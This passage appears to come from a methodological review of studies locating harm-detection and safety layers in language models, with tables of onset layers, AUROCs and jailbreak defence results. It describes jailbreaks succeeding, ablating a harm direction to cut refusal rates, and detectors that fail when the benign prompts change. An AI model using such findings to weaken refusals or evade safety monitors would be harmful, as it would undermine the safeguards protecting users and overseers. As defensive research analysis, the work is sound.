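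A CV of 0.0232 means the score at layer 3 typically differed from its average by about 2%. It doesn't measure how often layer 3 was the first peak, which also depends on the scores of neighbouring layers. Suppose the score averages 0.31 at layer 3 and 0.30 at layer 4, and both vary independently with a CV of 0.0232. Layer 4 would score higher than layer 3 in about 16% of groups, and the first peak would move. If layer 4 averaged 0.25, this would almost never happen. The CV could also be large while the peak stays at layer 3, for example if every layer's score were 30% higher in one group than in another.

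A low CV is not a sign of an onset either. Layer 1's CV is almost as low as layer 3's, and dividing the standard deviation by the average gives layers with high scores a lower CV. With the same standard deviation of 0.007, a layer that averages 0.31 has a CV of 0.023, while one that averages 0.16 has a CV of 0.044.

The scores in this test are also averages over many prompt pairs. If each group had 100 pairs, individual pairs would vary about ten times as much as the group averages, which is roughly 23% at layer 3. The first peak could then differ widely between captions even if all five groups agreed.

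Shi and colleagues could have answered the question more directly by listing the layer their rule selected in each group. Five groups would still be too few for much confidence. Even if the rule selected layer 3 in all five, it could still select a different layer in up to 45% of groups overall, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Different kinds of harm

Mohammad and Bayazıt report the average onset layer for seven groups of harmful prompts in two 32-layer models. They define onset as the first layer at which a prompt's projection onto the harm direction passes their threshold.

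| Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The earliest and latest groups are 12.0 layers apart in Llama and 15.4 in OLMo2. The two models differ by at most 1.9 layers for each group, and the order of the groups is the same in both. In these data, the onset layer therefore depends much more on the kind of prompt than on the model. A filter that read only the first ten layers of Llama would stop before the average onset of five of the seven groups.

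The groups overlap, though, because "jailbreak" and "direct request" describe a prompt's form, while the other five describe its topic. A jailbreak that asks for help with an assault could belong to two groups. To separate the effects of form and topic, a researcher would need direct and disguised versions of the same requests within each topic.

The averages are also hard to interpret without their spread. Some harmful prompts may never pass the threshold, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts them. Suppose 80% of the stereotype prompts cross at layer 16 and the rest never cross. If the paper counts the rest as layer 32, the average is 19.2, even though no prompt crossed after layer 16.

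Social stereotypes may also come last because Mohammad and Bayazıt learn one direction per layer for all kinds of harm. The onset therefore shows when a prompt starts to resemble the typical harmful prompt in the training data, and prompts about stereotypes may never resemble it closely. The projections of stereotype prompts rise in 58% of the steps between layers, closer to the 49% for benign prompts than to the 83% for jailbreaks. Mohammad and Bayazıt accept that a single direction is not enough for such diffuse harms. A direction learned only from stereotypes might separate them from benign prompts many layers earlier.

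### Why jailbreaks come earliest

It is surprising that jailbreaks have the earliest onset, since they disguise a request, and a model should need more layers to recognise an intent that is harder to work out. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the early onset to the way jailbreaks escalate over several steps and reveal their intent gradually. But here they confuse word order with layer order. They read the last token, which can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer, so an intent that becomes clear only in the final sentence is available as early as one stated at the beginning.

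The paper is also inconsistent about direct requests. In an appendix, it claims that trajectories add little on a benchmark of simple harmful requests because the model resolves their intent in early layers. But in its table of onset layers, direct requests have an onset of 14.2 in Llama, almost seven layers later than jailbreaks.

Style is a more plausible explanation. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that attention in layers 1 to 6 distinguishes poems from prose, and Zhou and colleagues could tell jailbreaks, plain malicious prompts and normal prompts apart by layer 5. Early layers could register role-play, elaborate scenarios and long instructions without any information about harm. If these features were more common in the harmful training prompts than in the benign ones, the learned direction would partly measure them, and jailbreaks would cross the threshold early because of their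 style. Prompt length could have the same effect. Even a small contribution might be enough to push jailbreaks over the threshold, since the average harmful projection is still near zero around layer 7, which suggests that the threshold is low.

Harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak would test whether the early onset reflects the form or the harmful content. If they also crossed the threshold around layer 7, the early onset would reflect the form.

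The early crossing doesn't seem to mark the layer at which the harm direction matters most for refusal. In an intervention on 200 jailbreak prompts, Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the part of the last token's hidden state that lies along the harm direction:

new h = h − (h·v)·v

Llama refused 94.5% of the prompts without the intervention. Intervening at the layer where the projection rose most steeply, typically between layers 14 and 18, reduced the refusal rate to 61.0%. Intervening at layer 4 reduced it to 89.0%, and at layer 30 to 88.0%. The experiment didn't test layer 7 or a random direction at the steepest layer. The random direction would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model at that depth. Still, the effect is largest well after the average onset for jailbreaks.

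### Stable directions don't guarantee a stable layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt's main evidence of stability is that the harm directions hardly changed between five random selections of the training prompts. The directions' average cosine similarity ranged from 0.972 to 0.994 across five depths in four models.

Directions this similar can still produce different onsets. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°. Suppose a hidden state has a projection of 0.10 on the first direction and 0.30 on the perpendicular direction towards which the second one tilts. Its projection on the second direction is

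0.97 · 0.10 + 0.243 · 0.30 ≈ 0.17

where 0.243 is the sine of the angle. If projections rise from zero at layer 8 to 0.4 at layer 32, they gain about 0.017 per layer, so a change of 0.07 moves the crossing by about four layers. Real hidden states may lie in less unfavourable positions, but the cosine between directions can't rule this out. It would be easy to recompute the onset layer for each of the five selections.

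Random samples from one collection are also a mild test, because they share the same style and mix of topics. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a harder test by training their detector, HERALD, on one collection and testing it on another. With Llama, its F1 score on HarmBench was 97.6 after training on WildGuardMix but 84.9 after training on Aegis, another collection of safety prompts. The drop was 12.7 points for Mistral and 8.8 for OLMo2, although the paper describes the losses as 4 to 8 points. So the learned directions, or the classifier built on them, depend considerably on the source of the prompts. The paper doesn't report whether the onset layer changed.

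In another version of this test, they trained only on HarmBench, which contains no benign prompts. The method needs both classes, so they must have added benign prompts from elsewhere, but the paper doesn't identify them.

### A different set of benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts can determine whether there is any difference to detect. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's uncertainty changes along a prompt. At each token, they converted a chosen layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and computed their entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

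They then measured whether the entropy tended to rise or fall from the start of the prompt to the end. One measure, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in a given direction. Another is Kendall's τ, which compares every token with every later one:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

If entropy goes from 5 to 4, then 4.5, then 3, it falls in two of the three steps. Of the six pairs of values, one rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Falling entropy indicated a harmful prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but rising entropy did in Gemma-7b. Nikolenko and colleagues fixed one direction for each model.

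They first compared three sets of harmful requests with ordinary benign prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. Then they replaced these with the benign half of JailbreakBench, which contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives the average AUROC for monotonicity at one layer of each model:

| Model | Layer | Ordinary benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
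|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 19 | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two classes and conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. Their conclusion seems right, but overlap alone doesn't explain the numbers. Complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5, whereas Llama's AUROC against harmful requests from StrongREJECT was 0.090. The measure still separates the two collections very well, but in the wrong direction, giving the harmless prompt the more "harmful" score about nine times in ten.

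Its results for Llama suggest a simpler pattern, in which the measure places whole collections of prompts on one scale. UltraChat seems to be at one end, with JailbreakBench's benign prompts close to AdvBench at the other, "harmful" end. Compared with UltraChat, AdvBench was the easiest harmful set to detect (0.971), followed by HarmBench (0.956) and StrongREJECT (0.790). Compared with JailbreakBench's benign prompts, the order was the same, but the scores were only about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.09.

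Prompt length could produce such a scale. Entropy is often high at the start of a text, where almost anything can follow, and falls as the context narrows the possibilities. This initial fall may dominate a one-sentence instruction, but it is only a small part of a long message. Nikolenko and colleagues note that length affects entropy, and they leave a comparison with simple length, wording and topic baselines to future work.

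These results don't show how far the onset layer moves, because the JailbreakBench figures cover only one layer per model. But at these layers, all three models would meet an average AUROC threshold of 0.75 with ordinary benign prompts, and none would with JailbreakBench.

### Mathematics as the benign comparison

*TERM* bases its separability curves on a different kind of entropy, that of the attention weights. At each layer, it averages the normalised entropy over all heads and the selected tokens. It measures how well this average separates the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The best layers reach an AUROC close to 1.

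A mathematics problem differs from a harmful request in almost every respect, including topic, sentence structure and numbers, so the near-perfect separation is weak evidence about harmfulness. HERALD's results also suggest that mathematics is an easy comparison. It flagged no GSM8K problem as harmful with any of its four chat models, but flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the everyday instructions in Alpaca. A curve drawn with GSM8K could rise at the layer where the model separates arithmetic from ordinary language, and a curve drawn with Alpaca might rise at a different layer.

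*TERM* cautions that the level of attention entropy is not a reliable sign of risk, because harmless prompts can spread attention widely and a short malicious template can concentrate it. Its defence therefore compares the entropy during the reply with the entropy at the end of the same prompt. If attention becomes persistently more diffuse, the defence shrinks or reverses what the chosen layer adds to the residual stream.

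With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of jailbreaks that failed from 38.14% to 97.00%, averaged over seven attacks. Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests fell from 5.60% to 1.43%. When *TERM* removed the comparison with the prompt, those refusals rose to 77.83%. This test is less informative than it looks, because entropy is never negative, so without a value to subtract, the defence would be active on nearly every prompt.

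The defence offers some evidence that a layer chosen with simple prompts can be useful on harder ones. *TERM* used only direct harmful requests and mathematics problems to draw the curves that guided its choice of layer, and the intervention still worked against jailbreaks. This transfer was not guaranteed, because plots of the hidden states show the seven attacks in different regions, some of them overlapping with harmless prompts.

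### Different models

Li and colleagues located their safety layers partly by counting refusals, and used the same procedure for each model. These are their ranges for three models with 32 layers each, counting from 0:

| Model | Safety layers | Part of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 19% to 47% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 19% to 41% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 34% to 50% |

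The two Llama models begin to separate harmful from benign prompts at the same layer, while Phi-3 begins five layers later. Converting the layers to relative depth doesn't remove this difference, because all three models have the same number of layers.

*TERM* found a similar pattern in nine newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Attention entropy separated harmful requests from mathematics best over a continuous range of layers, mainly in the early to middle layers. The relative depth of this range varied between models, so *TERM* selects a layer separately for each one. Models from the same family tended to peak at similar depths, so the nine models provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated models would.

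Even with a layer chosen for each model, the benefit was uneven. The share of failed jailbreaks rose from 44.57% to 87.00% in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 66.71% to 68.43% in Qwen3-8B. Model size may explain part of this difference, but the gains don't change steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

Nikolenko and colleagues place their signal deeper, in a broad band from about 50% to 85% of the network. Their appendix gives the AUROC at eight layers of each model, which makes it possible to apply one threshold to two measures computed from the same prompts. The table shows the first tested layer with an AUROC above 0.75 when the benign prompts are ordinary ones:

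| Model | Number of layers | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7b | 28 | 19 | 11 |

Llama has the earliest onset of the three models by one measure and the latest by the other. Both measures describe the same trend in the same entropies, so a small change in the definition can reverse a comparison between models. In Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4, compared with 0.941 at layer 22, so its signal is not concentrated in the middle of the network as claimed.

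These layers are approximate, because the true crossing could lie anywhere after the previous tested layer, which for Kendall's τ in Llama was layer 17. None of the appendix's values is below 0.5, so it also seems to use whichever direction separates the prompts better. For Kendall's τ in Gemma's last layer, the appendix gives 0.553, whereas the main text gives 0.458. Choosing the direction this way inflates weak scores most, so it could make some onsets look earlier than they are.

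Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, are base models, so refusal training can't explain their early or late onsets, though it could explain the safety layers that Li and colleagues found in chat models. Comparing the two studies doesn't separate differences between models from differences in training and in what the researchers measured.

### Reasoning models

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched on. They report an average onset of 7.1 for jailbreaks, compared with 7.4 for the instruct version, and conclude that the pattern persists. But their table gives 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and has no entry for Qwen3-8B. The share of rising steps in the same comparison, 0.83, also matches Llama's. They may have compared Qwen with Llama by mistake, or the two models may share both figures.

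The test would be easy in any case. The thinking mode is a setting of the same model, and they read the last token of the prompt before the model had written any reasoning, so only the template could make the hidden states differ. A harder test would compare the onset layer before, during and after the reasoning. The drop in AUROC that Weng and colleagues found partway through the reasoning could occur with or without a change in that layer.

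Only some of the tests in the table below recomputed the selected layer. In those tests, the layer differed by as little as 0.4 layers between two models and by as much as 18 layers between two measures in the same model.

| What changed | What moved, and by how much | Selected layer reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Group of sensitive captions | Attention score at layer 3: CV of 2.3% | No |
| Random selection of training prompts | Harm direction: average cosine from 0.972 to 0.994 | No |
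| Kind of harmful prompt | Average onset: 7.4 to 19.4 in Llama, 5.9 to 21.3 in OLMo2 | Yes |
| Llama or OLMo2, same kind of prompt | Average onset: 0.4 to 1.9 layers | Yes |
| Ordinary or sensitive benign prompts | AUROC in Llama at layer 22: 0.941 to 0.348 | No |
| Monotonicity or Kendall's τ | First tested layer above 0.75 in Llama: 4 to 22 | Yes, from the published AUROCs |
| Llama-3 or Phi-3 chat model | Start of the safety layers: 6 to 11 | Yes |
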